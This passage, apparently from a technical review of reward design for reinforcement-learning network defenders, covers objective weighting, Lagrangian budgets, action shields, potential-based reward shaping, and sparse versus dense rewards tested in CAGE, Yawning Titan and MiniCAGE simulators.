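Training a separate policy for each set of weights avoids this problem, but training time grows quickly as objectives are added. Each policy took about four hours to train, so the set of 11 took about as long as the Pareto-conditioned network, which took 48 hours. With the same spacing of weights, three objectives would require 66 policies and four would require 286, or nearly seven weeks of computation. The study used only one scripted attacker in the main experiment, so the front could look different against another.

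### Changing priorities after training

Mujtaba and colleagues, at the software company Kitware, tested a way to change priorities without training a new defender for each set of priorities. They used the database, web and authentication servers that they had added to CAGE 2 but left out of its reward. Attacks on the database server damage confidentiality and availability, attacks on the web server damage integrity and availability, and attacks on the authentication server damage all three.

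The study's overall damage score, the resilience drop, gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. All servers have the same basic cost, so a successful attack on the authentication server counts as 1, one on the database server as 0.8, and one on the web server as 0.4.

The researchers compared two ways of adding an objective. One pays the defender a bonus during training:

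$$r_t = r^{\text{CAGE}}_t + \lambda b_t$$

Here $r^{\text{CAGE}}_t$ is the rescaled CAGE 2 reward, and $b_t$ is 1 if the defender's action improves the chosen attribute and 0 otherwise. A larger λ gives the attribute more influence. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus can change which policy is best, as intended. Changing the attribute or λ requires retraining the defender.

The alternative leaves the trained defender alone and mixes its policy with another:

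$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{align}}$ rates each action by its immediate effect on the chosen attribute and favours those with high ratings. Control belongs to the original defender when α is 0 and to the alignment policy when α is 1. Setting α to 0.5 is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step to decide which policy acts. In an adaptive version, α rises to 1 when the defender observes that the attacker has hit a relevant server, and otherwise stays at 0.

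Mujtaba and colleagues tested these methods on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts, with five training runs for each defender and 100 test episodes. Their "alignment" score is the share of steps in which the defender takes an action approved for the chosen attribute. With λ at 3, the bonus-trained defenders' average score fell from about 0.91 on 16 hosts to 0.83 on 31, 0.45 on 46 and 0.09 on 61, while the mixed policies' scores hardly changed.

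That stability is largely built into the method. The alignment policy takes approved actions in every step and the original defender takes almost none, so choosing between them by coin toss must give a score of about 0.5 on a network of any size. A high score also doesn't mean that the actions were useful. The next table therefore includes damage, using results against an attacker who wanders through the network and targets the three added servers. Each entry gives alignment, then the resilience drop (lower is better).

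| Defender | Hosts | Confidentiality | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 0.00, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.61 |
| Bonus, λ = 3 | 16 | 0.90, 0.27 | 0.89, 0.01 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 16 | 1.00, 0.27 | 1.00, 0.09 |
| Adaptive | 16 | 0.52, 0.28 | 0.52, 0.08 |
| Original | 61 | 0.00, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.61 |
| Bonus, λ = 3 | 61 | 0.06, 0.35 | 0.00, 0.61 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 61 | 1.00, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.08 |
| Adaptive | 61 | 0.52, 0.32 | 0.52, 0.08 |

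For availability, the bonus failed on the largest network, where damage was as high as with the original defender. But for confidentiality, the bonus-trained defender prevented most of the damage that the alignment policy prevented, although it took approved actions in only 6 per cent of steps. The alignment scores for these two cases are almost the same, despite the difference in damage prevented.

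The integrity results have a different problem, because the total resilience drop doesn't show whether integrity itself improved. On the three larger networks, no method reduced this drop much below the original defender's, even when alignment was 1. This is probably because a defender focused on integrity leaves the database server exposed, and attacks on that server count twice as much as attacks on the web server.

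Protecting the added servers also lowered defenders' scores on the original reward. On the 16-host network, the original defender averaged −588. Among defenders protecting confidentiality, the bonus-trained one averaged −723, the adaptive one −970, and the one with α at 1 −3,648. The last did worse than a defender that only monitored the network, which averaged −3,199. In this case the bonus-trained defender lost less reward than any of the mixed ones and allowed no more damage.

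When the attacker on the 16-host network ignored the added servers, the adaptive defender's extra protection was not needed, and it averaged −731, almost the same as the original defender's −729. But when it protected availability on the 61-host network against an attacker who targeted the added servers, it averaged −17,074, compared with −9,248 for the defender that only monitored. The adaptive defender also reacts only after an attack has succeeded, so the server is unprotected for at least one step.

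Rewards on the larger networks should be interpreted with some caution because the simulator seems to have scored something that the published formula omits. With α at 1, the availability defender lost an average of 96 points per step on the 61-host network. Under the formula, the maximum loss is 72 per step, even if the attacker controlled every host and every host counted as a server.

Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus failed on large networks because its signal became too diluted as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. The alignment policy had an advantage because its ratings already identified the useful actions. The results are good evidence that a bonus that works on a small network may need retuning for a larger one, but they don't show that training with a bonus must fail.

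### Why a finite penalty is a price

Weights, bonuses and mixed policies all trade one harm against another, even when the operator wants to rule one harm out. Suppose an action gains 5 points but has a 3 per cent chance of incurring a safety penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 3, so the defender gains 2 points on average by taking the risk. To outweigh the gain, the penalty would need to exceed about 167, or 500 if the chance were 1 per cent.

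A finite penalty can be large enough if the designer knows the greatest possible gain and the smallest probability that matters. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) derives minimum penalties for a power-grid controller that keep violations within a chosen tolerance. The proof relies on assumptions about the constraints, including that their gradients are linearly independent (roughly, that no constraint duplicates a combination of the others). The paper recommends starting with the minimum penalty and raising it if violations are still too large.

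Designers of learning defenders usually cannot calculate such a minimum. Choosing a very large number instead can make learning harder, as one setting with larger penalties did against Meander in the 2023 CAGE 2 experiments.

### Setting a limit with a Lagrange multiplier

Constrained optimisation lets the operator set a limit instead of a price. The defender maximises its expected return $J_r$ while keeping an expected cost $J_c$, such as the number of restorations per episode, within a budget *B*:

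$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B$$

The usual way to train such a defender is to add a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which acts as an adjustable penalty on the cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\mu) = J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-B\bigr)$$

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the budget and updates the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \mu + \eta(\hat{J}_c - B)\}$$

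The step size η controls how quickly μ changes. If the budget is 50 restorations, the defender averages 355 and η is 0.01, μ rises by 3.05, and the next batch of training penalises each restoration more heavily. If the average later falls to 15.5, μ falls by about 0.35 per update until it reaches zero. The operator only has to set the budget, and the penalty is adjusted during training to meet it.

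The best solution may involve choosing between policies at random. Suppose the budget allows an average of five restorations, and the only good policies use none or ten. The defender can average five by tossing a coin to choose between them. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses the more general result that, with a finite number of states and one constraint, there is an optimal strategy that randomly mixes two fixed ones. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) applies the same theory to a system that must keep enough nodes working. The penalty is one unit per node, plus the multiplier whenever the number of nodes falls below a required minimum.

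These exact results apply to small, well-specified models. When the policy is a neural network, training may reach only a local optimum, a solution that is the best among similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. *TCRL* (2026), which studies constrained learning under attack, claims convergence only to a local optimum, and only with suitable learning rates and limited noise.

Even an exact solution guarantees only that the average stays within the budget. A defender that makes no restorations in half its episodes and 100 in the other half meets a budget of 50 on average, but exceeds it half the time.

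*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tested action budgets in CAGE 4. In each 500-step episode, the five defenders shared budgets of 50 restorations, 10 restorations without a visible alert, and 20 firewall changes. The constrained defenders used Lagrange multipliers and a rule that blocked budgeted actions once the relevant budget ran out. An extended version added several features, including a network model that predicted how each action would affect the attacker's spread. The table shows the results for the restoration budget.

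| Defender | Average return | Restorations per episode | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| Unconstrained | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| Constrained | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Constrained, extended | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The constraints greatly reduced restorations. But a defender that did nothing scored higher than both constrained defenders and never exceeded a budget, so an operator would have no reason to deploy either one on the basis of these results. The extended version's average was below 50, even though it broke the budget in about one episode in seven.

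Blocking did not prevent every violation, because it began only after the budget was used up. Five defenders act at once, so several could restore machines in the same step when only one restoration remained. Silva presents the violation rates as evidence from the benchmark and makes no formal guarantee. The training runs were short, at 200 episodes in the main comparison. All the returns were far below the −113 that Silva cites for the best hand-designed entry in the CAGE 4 challenge, though Silva does not treat that figure as a direct comparison. A more capable defender might lose much less security by staying within the budgets.

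An operator can also apply a limit when choosing between finished models. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compared three systems that choose which alerts human analysts should investigate. They allowed at most 10 per cent of the chosen alerts to be harmless, and tested the systems on 74,909 real alerts, sorted into 503 groups so that all the alerts in a group had the same features. When each system chose its top 32 groups, all three met the limit, and the reinforcement learning system chose no harmless alerts.

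This limit does not cover missed threats. The reinforcement learning system could select up to 298 groups without including a harmless alert, but those groups contained at most 30 per cent of the threats in the data. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers counted. When they ranked individual alerts instead of groups, about half of the system's top 10,487 were harmless, far above the 10 per cent limit.

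### Putting the objectives in order

A lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This gives higher objectives strict priority, which a finite bonus for meeting a goal cannot provide.

Under a strict ordering, a small difference in the top objective outweighs any difference in the others. Suppose one defender loses a critical server in 1.0 per cent of episodes and causes users to lose 200 hours of service a month. Another loses the server in 1.1 per cent of episodes and causes users to lose 10 hours. If protecting the server comes first, the first defender ranks higher. Yet in a test of 1,000 episodes, the two would differ by one lost server, which could easily be due to chance.

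Designers can deal with this by treating results within a tolerance as tied. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the ordering would select the defender with only 10 hours of lost service. But setting the tolerance requires a judgement about how much security the operator would give up for better service.

An ordering also sets no minimum standard. If every available defender loses the server in at least 30 per cent of episodes, the ordering still picks the best of them, whereas none would meet a constraint that limits losses to 1 per cent of episodes. Both methods depend on estimated averages, so neither rules out a bad result in a particular episode.

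There is little evidence on how well orderings work for cyber defence. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried a lexicographic method on their modified CAGE 2 network, but it ran slowly and had not matched the returns of multi-objective PPO by the time they submitted the paper. They suggest it may be better suited to enforcing constraints.

Silva used an ordering to screen individual actions. When the screen rejects a proposed action, it looks for replacements that would keep the defenders within every budget. Among these, it favours those with at most a 5 per cent predicted chance of exceeding the restoration budget in the next 100 steps, then compares smaller differences in predicted risk and cost. In a test of 100 episodes with one random seed, the extended defender exceeded its restoration budget in 5 per cent of episodes instead of 13.8 per cent, and its average return rose to −7,331. But it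 exceeded the firewall budget in 31 per cent of episodes, averaging 105 changes against a limit of 20, although the ordering put staying within every budget first.

### Blocking actions outright

Removing an action before the defender can take it gives the strongest guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes pre-shields, which give the agent a list of allowed actions, from post-shields, which check the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. The action masks used in cyber simulators are pre-shields.

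If a shield works correctly and every command passes through it, a rule such as "never isolate the authentication server" holds in every episode, whatever the reward. The guarantee is weaker for a rule such as "never restore a clean machine", because the shield depends on a detector to identify clean machines. If the detector is imperfect, the shield will sometimes allow a clean machine to be restored or block the restoration of a compromised one. Both rules constrain only the defender's actions, so an attacker can still take the authentication server offline.

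*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes a recovery policy, which takes control when the system seems likely to enter an unsafe state. This can help when danger is easier to recognise than the best way to avoid it, but it still depends on recognising the danger in time.

Shields also affect training. If the defender proposes a restoration and the shield replaces it with monitoring, the learning algorithm should credit the result to monitoring. Silva's code records the replacement for this reason, although the paper notes that such interventions can still bias learning. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking invalid actions in training so that the defender does not waste time on them, and making it easy to add or remove restrictions. They note that these masks can be generated from preconditions, which state what must be true before an action is possible.

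Recent systems apply the same idea to language models, which may propose actions that nobody listed in advance. *PocketAgents* (2026) places a boundary between the model and the network. The model submits a structured report, and the boundary carries out the requested action only if the report is correctly formatted and the action is within that agent's permitted scope. In 18 test runs of one family of attacks, where the only available action was to block a network connection, the boundary could distinguish valid blocks, decisions to do nothing and badly formed reports, but a valid report can still name the wrong connection.

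*CyberLLM* (2026), a defence system for vehicles, checks every step of a proposed response against fixed rules. The objective must be on an approved list, the action must suit that objective, the information behind it must come from an authenticated source, and any changes must go to a trusted destination. A separate language model also judges whether the action serves the objective. It can mistakenly block a useful response, but it cannot authorise one that the rules forbid.

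## Adding rewards to guide learning

### Why rare rewards slow learning

Limits and shields restrict what a defender may do, but they don't help it find a good policy. It depends on the reward for that, and a sparse reward may give it nothing to learn from for a long time. Suppose a CAGE 2 defender earned a reward only after choosing three particular actions in a row. An untrained defender that picks at random from its 145 actions would choose that sequence about once in three million attempts. Every other attempt would return zero, so PPO would have no signal for favouring one action over another. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that agents in sparse-reward tasks need many steps before they observe any information about the reward.

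Even when the reward arrives, the learning algorithm has to determine which action led to it. If a restoration saves the network but the reward comes 50 steps later, the defender has taken 50 other actions by then, and it may need many more episodes to identify the restoration as the useful one.

Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. The added rewards can also change which policy is best. For example, the Cyberwheel bonus for blocking an attacker may speed up learning, but it also encourages the defender to isolate hosts that are probably clean.

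### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number, Φ, called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how good the state is. At each step the defender receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the current state, *s′* is the next one and γ is the discount factor used in training. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that it is the only form with this guarantee when the designer knows nothing else about the decision process. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular simulator, but the designer has to show that case by case. The bonuses that Bates and colleagues added to penalty-free steps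 in their 2023 experiments did not have this form.

A natural potential for network defence is the negative of the number of compromised hosts. The next table shows a four-step incident, with γ = 0.99, in which an attacker compromises two hosts and the defender then restores both. The last column shows each added reward discounted back to the start.

| Step | Compromised before | Compromised after | Added reward | Discounted value |
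|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | +1.01 | +0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

The defender learns at once that each restoration helped, but the additions sum to zero over the incident. The same cancellation happens in an episode of any length, because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

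$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total shaping reward depends only on the first and last states, so it would be the same if the two hosts had stayed compromised for 50 steps before the defender restored them. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot penalise a long compromise more than a short one, and the ordinary reward still has to do that. With a plain penalty of 1 per compromised host per step, the total penalty keeps growing for as long as the attacker stays.

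The effect on individual choices is also simple. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the relation between the value of an action before and after shaping:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here *Q* is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose two hosts are compromised, and that restoring one has a value of −5 and monitoring has a value of −8. The potential is −2, so shaping raises both values by 2, to −3 and −6. Restoring is still better by 3. If the potential also depends on the action, the shift differs between actions, and the agent has to correct for it when choosing one.

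According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A designer could therefore give the hosts in one zone a larger potential when a mission begins, as long as the shaping reward at each step uses the old potential for the current state and the new one for the next state.

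But a poor potential can slow learning. If a designer mistakenly used the number of compromised hosts as the potential, instead of its negative, the defender would receive a positive reward every time the attacker compromised another host. It would still learn to defend with enough training, but early on these rewards would encourage it to let the attacker succeed. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so designers don't have to write one by hand. It proves that this method converges in problems with few enough states to list in a table, but CAGE 2 has too many.

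### The end of the episode

The cancellation leaves one term that depends on the defender's actions, the potential of the last state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this term can change the best policy. In its example, an agent can finish in either of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the shaped returns are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the state with no reward becomes the better choice whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

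The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends in. Grześ points out that episodes with a fixed number of steps also need this, since any state can be the last. A state keeps its usual potential when it occurs earlier in an episode.

The condition matters because most cyber simulators use fixed-length episodes. Under the CAGE 2 reward, restoring a compromised user host in the final step lowers the total by 0.9, so the defender should leave it alone. If the designer adds the potential from the table but doesn't set its final value to zero, restoring the host raises the added reward by 0.99. The defender then learns to restore the host in the final step for a net gain of 0.09. With the final potential set to zero, the added reward in that step is the same whichever action the defender takes.

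A defender that enters the final step with five compromised hosts receives a last added reward of +5. This reward cancels the penalties the defender received earlier, when the attacker took those hosts.

The condition also applies when several agents learn together. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Earlier researchers had proved that potential-based shaping neither creates nor removes such equilibria, but Grześ shows that a non-zero final potential can create a new one.

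### Does hidden information rule it out?

Bates and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it "remains an open question" whether designers can construct a potential under the partial observability of cyber defence. A defender in CAGE 2 cannot see how many hosts are compromised, so it could not compute the potential in the table. But the simulator can compute it from the true state, as it does the standard CAGE 2 reward.

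The guarantee still holds in that case. The terms cancel along the sequence of true states, whatever the defender observed on the way. With the final potential set to zero, the expected return of any policy π changes from *J*(π) to

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The last term depends only on how episodes begin, so it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, including for policies that choose actions from alerts alone. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that others had already extended the theory to partially observable problems.

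On a live network, the designer would have to use an estimate, such as the number of hosts with unresolved alarms. The terms still cancel, as they would for any series of numbers, unless a number changes between its two uses. For example, if an analyst clears a host overnight and the software recalculates yesterday's potential, the defender may receive a penalty for the alarm without the reward that should offset it.

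Partial observability can slow learning. Suppose an attacker takes a server without raising an alert while the defender is placing a decoy on another machine. The defender receives a penalty of about 1 that nothing in its observations explains, and the learning algorithm counts it against the decoy. Such accidents average out over enough episodes, but the noise they add makes it harder to learn from fewer episodes. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much shaping helps a defender that sees only alerts.

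Forbes and colleagues also convert curiosity bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small grid-world tasks, their method stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. Curiosity bonuses made CAGE 2 defenders perform worse in the 2023 experiments. Testing the converted bonus would help show whether the original bonus had changed the goal or only made learning harder.

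### Shaping in simulated cyber defence

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, used potential-based shaping with a double oracle algorithm, which multiplies the amount of training required because it trains new policies in every round. The algorithm starts with small pools of attackers and defenders and plays them against each other. It finds the best mixture of policies for each side, given the other side's mixture. It then trains a new attacker against the mixed defenders and a new defender against the mixed attackers, adds both to the pools and repeats until neither side can train a policy that improves its result.

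Each round needs at least two new training runs, and Palmer and colleagues introduced the reward shaping to shorten them. They evaluated it as part of the algorithm. They also let each side use several learning methods per round instead of one, so that researchers can compare the growing number of published defenders within the same framework.

An ordinary bonus would be especially harmful here. The algorithm is valuable because it stops when no newly trained attacker can beat the current defenders, which is some evidence that they are hard to exploit. If a bonus had changed the attacker's objective, the attacker's failure would be little evidence about the original game. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, though an attacker may still fail because its training was too short.

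*Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, 2026), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, presents a way to train defenders faster when attackers keep changing their strategy. The method periodically adds information about the network to the reward, including how important each node is and which nodes the attacker has compromised. Dasgupta tested it on several layouts of a simulated enterprise network and reports that defenders learned significantly faster and were more effective.

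An added reward can speed up learning and still change the goal. A designer who wants to guarantee that the goal stays the same could put the same information into a potential equal to the negative of the total importance of all compromised nodes. The defender would then lose about 10 as soon as a server of importance 10 was compromised, and regain the same amount on restoring it. A flat bonus of 10 for each restoration of that server would not come with a matching penalty, and its effect on the best policy would depend on the other reward terms.

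### Five rewards and a common score

Another way to avoid bad shaping is not to shape the reward at all. In the most detailed test of this idea, Bates and colleagues trained defenders on three sparse and two dense rewards. They used Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 released alongside *CybORG++*.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
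| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, plus action penalties | Standard CAGE 2 reward |

For each reward and setting, the researchers trained 25 defenders from different random starts and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The Yawning Titan networks were simple chains of 2 to 50 nodes, and the attacker always entered at the same point. The project took about 1,478 processor days in total.

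The researchers compared all the defenders by the ground truth score, which is the larger of two counts of compromised nodes, one taken during the step and one at its end:

$$\text{score}_t = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}})$$

In their example, the attacker brings the number of compromised nodes to three during a step, and the defender then restores one. A reward computed at the end of the step counts two compromised nodes, but the ground truth score, where lower is better, is three. The difference matters because an attacker may steal data from a machine before the defender restores it.

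They also measured tail risk, or how bad the worst episodes are, using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, here 5 per cent. Suppose a defender allows one compromised host in 950 test episodes and ten in the other 50. Its average is 1.45, which looks good, but its CVaR is 10.

The last variable was the order of play. In some Yawning Titan runs the attacker moved first in every step, and in others the defender did. In a third version, which the researchers call random, chance decided who moved first at the start of the episode, and the order then switched every step. This meant the attacker could move twice before the defender responded. Bates and colleagues consider this version the most realistic because real attackers do not take turns.

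### Results in Yawning Titan

The next table gives the average number of compromised nodes across all network sizes and orders of play, for defenders that could scan, restore nodes and place decoys.

| Reward | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 1.38–2.63 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.02–3.36 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 5.10–7.32 | 6.52 |
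| Simple dense | 6.29 | 5.14–7.44 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 9.10–11.47 | 10.90 |

The two functions that reward a clean network did far better than either dense reward. The difference between the two clean-network rewards is less certain because their intervals overlap. More than half of every average comes from the 50-node networks, where there are more nodes to lose. On two-node networks, the complex dense reward averaged 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the sparse positive reward and 0.92 for the sparse positive-negative reward.

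In the breakdown by network size, the published score of 8.73 for the complex dense reward on five-node networks must be wrong, because those networks cannot have more than five compromised nodes. The overall average of 6.21 implies a score of about 1.65. The simple dense reward scored almost the same overall, and its figures are consistent, so the error does not affect the main comparison.

Results on the 50-node network depend heavily on the order of play. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 25 runs found the best possible policy.

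| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 (25) | 0.81 (24) | 18.04 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 (25) | 1.36 (23) | 26.98 |
| Complex dense | 10.05 (0) | 6.71 (0) | 31.44 |
| Simple dense | 12.53 (0) | 8.42 (0) | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 (0) | 24.33 (0) | 33.10 |

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.9, because the attacker strikes in 90 per cent of steps and always succeeds. The defender can only repair the damage before the step ends. When the defender moves first, a decoy can stop the attack, so a perfect score is zero. The sparse positive reward averaged 1.36 in this case because two of its 25 runs lost about 17 nodes each, while the other 23 were perfect.

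No reward was reliable in random order. Even the best left an average of 18 of the 50 nodes compromised. The best run for each of the two leading rewards averaged only 0.94 compromised nodes, so good policies existed, but most runs did not produce one.

The successful policies were very simple. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on either of the leading rewards restored a node in all 100 steps and placed no decoys, while those trained on the complex dense reward averaged 81 restorations and 19 decoys. When the defender moved first, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward placed decoys in 99 of 100 steps. An operator could hardly reimage a machine at every opportunity, but the sparse rewards give a defender no reason to act less often.

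These results also suggest that the dense rewards failed even though they favoured the right policy. The usual explanation is that dense rewards can bias defenders towards worse solutions, as Bates and colleagues warn. But with the attacker moving first, restoring the right node at every step would also earn the maximum under the simple dense reward, because every penalty would be zero. On the 50-node network, PPO did not find this policy in any of the 25 runs, so the problem there was in the learning.

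### When the sparse reward is really sparse

The sparse positive reward is sparse because it scores only one condition, but a defender can earn it often. Every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, and a trained defender that moves second earns the reward in all 100 steps. The sparse negative reward gives feedback rarely on a large network, because an attacker seldom takes all 50 nodes. The penalties become even rarer as the defender improves, so the defender has less and less to learn from.

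An earlier version of the study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), shows the same problem with the positive reward. Its defenders could only scan and restore. When the defender moves first, the attacker's latest successful attack is still in place at the end of the step, so the network is clean only in the 10 per cent of steps when the attacker does nothing. In this setting, the simple dense reward did better on larger networks.

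| Network size | Sparse positive | Simple dense |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

Adding decoys let the defender keep the network clean again, and the sparse positive reward then gave perfect scores on every network of up to 20 nodes. So the choice between sparse and dense rewards can depend on which actions the defender has.

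Which reward works best can also depend on the learning algorithm. The 2026 study repeated the Yawning Titan tests with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action. The leading rewards still performed best overall, averaging 1.12 and 1.48, compared with 3.80 for the simple dense reward and 5.44 for the complex one. But when the defender moved first, the simple dense reward averaged 0.77, better than the leading rewards' 1.25 and 2.12.

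### The closer contest in MiniCAGE

In MiniCAGE the advantage almost disappears. Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 1.29 compromised hosts (confidence interval 1.24 to 1.34), and those trained with the standard CAGE 2 reward averaged 1.41 (1.31 to 1.51). The next table compares the defenders in more detail. Counts are averages per 100-step episode.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 |
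|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Ground truth score, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Restorations | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

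The sparse positive defenders confined the attacker mostly to user machines, where it can do least harm, and used 19 fewer restorations per episode even though they were not penalised for restoring. Bates and colleagues regard this behaviour as better aligned with the aims of network security. The other defenders mostly left user machines alone, which gave the attacker a base from which to try again, and restored enterprise hosts, 57 times per episode on average. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the CAGE 2 reward, which penalises a restoration heavily compared with a compromised user host.

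However, the standard reward did better on the two measures of the worst outcomes. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, the sparse positive defenders had about 50 per cent more compromised hosts. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about 28 times in 100 episodes, compared with three with the standard reward. The ground truth score does not reflect this difference because it counts every host equally, whether it is the factory's most important server or a laptop.

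Which defender is preferable depends on the operator's priorities. Under CAGE 2's own penalties, 19 fewer restorations remove 19 penalty points and an extra quarter of a disruption adds 2.5, so the trade-off favours the sparse positive defender. An operator whose production line stops whenever the server goes down might weight disruptions more heavily.

The sparse positive reward's lack of a penalty for disruptions cannot fully explain the disruptions its defenders allowed. Defenders trained with the sparse positive-negative reward, which includes such a penalty, allowed nine times as many. Those trained with the sparse negative reward, which consists only of a penalty for disruptions, allowed the most, at 4.93 per episode.

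The same defenders also had mixed results when scored by the standard CAGE 2 reward. The sparse positive defenders had a worse average per step than the standard ones (−1.37 against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Bates and colleagues attribute the low average to disruptions of the server. By their published counts, however, the extra disruptions account for only 2.5 points of the 38-point gap in average score per episode. The better median suggests that a few very poor results account for much of the rest. The researchers also suggest that more tuning might solve the problem, or that the surest way to protect the server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker there, which they think no real organisation would accept.

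Bates and colleagues claim in a summary for the conference that the advantage of simple sparse rewards "grows with the size and realism of the environment". The Yawning Titan results support the claim about size, but the gap is under 10 per cent in MiniCAGE, the more realistic simulator, which contradicts the claim about realism. They also call the sparse defenders far more reproducible, but in MiniCAGE the final scores of the sparse positive runs varied more than those of the standard reward runs (0.46 against 0.31 on the paper's measure of spread).

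### Is it the sign of the reward?

The two leading rewards are also the only ones that can be positive, so the researchers tested whether the sign explained their success. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network gave 0 and any compromise gave -1. They also made a positive version of the simple dense reward, which gave 1 for each clean node. Episodes have a fixed length, so each change shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount and does not affect which policy is best.

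On 10-node networks with decoys, agents trained with the shifted sparse reward still found the best policy in all 25 runs under both fixed orders. In random order, they scored 1.22, compared with 0.99 for agents trained with the original. Agents trained with the positive dense reward scored 6.80 in random order, no better than the 6.33 scored with the negative version. The sign of the rewards was therefore not the main cause.

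Tests with a wider range of shifts showed that their effect depends partly on the training software. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another to predict returns, and the standard software limits the combined size of their updates. Adding a constant to every reward makes the predictions badly wrong at first, and correcting them uses up most of the limit, so the policy hardly changes. When Bates and colleagues gave each network its own limit and did some extra tuning, most shifts no longer mattered, but the largest one still gave worse results in random order with decoys (4.98, against 2.69 with no shift).

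They tried these larger shifts only on the sparse positive reward. A defender trained with the dense rewards can lose 50 points per step on the largest network, so these rewards may have the same problem, and separate limits might narrow the gap. The main experiments used default training settings for every reward, so it is unclear how much of the sparse rewards' lead would remain if the dense ones were carefully tuned.

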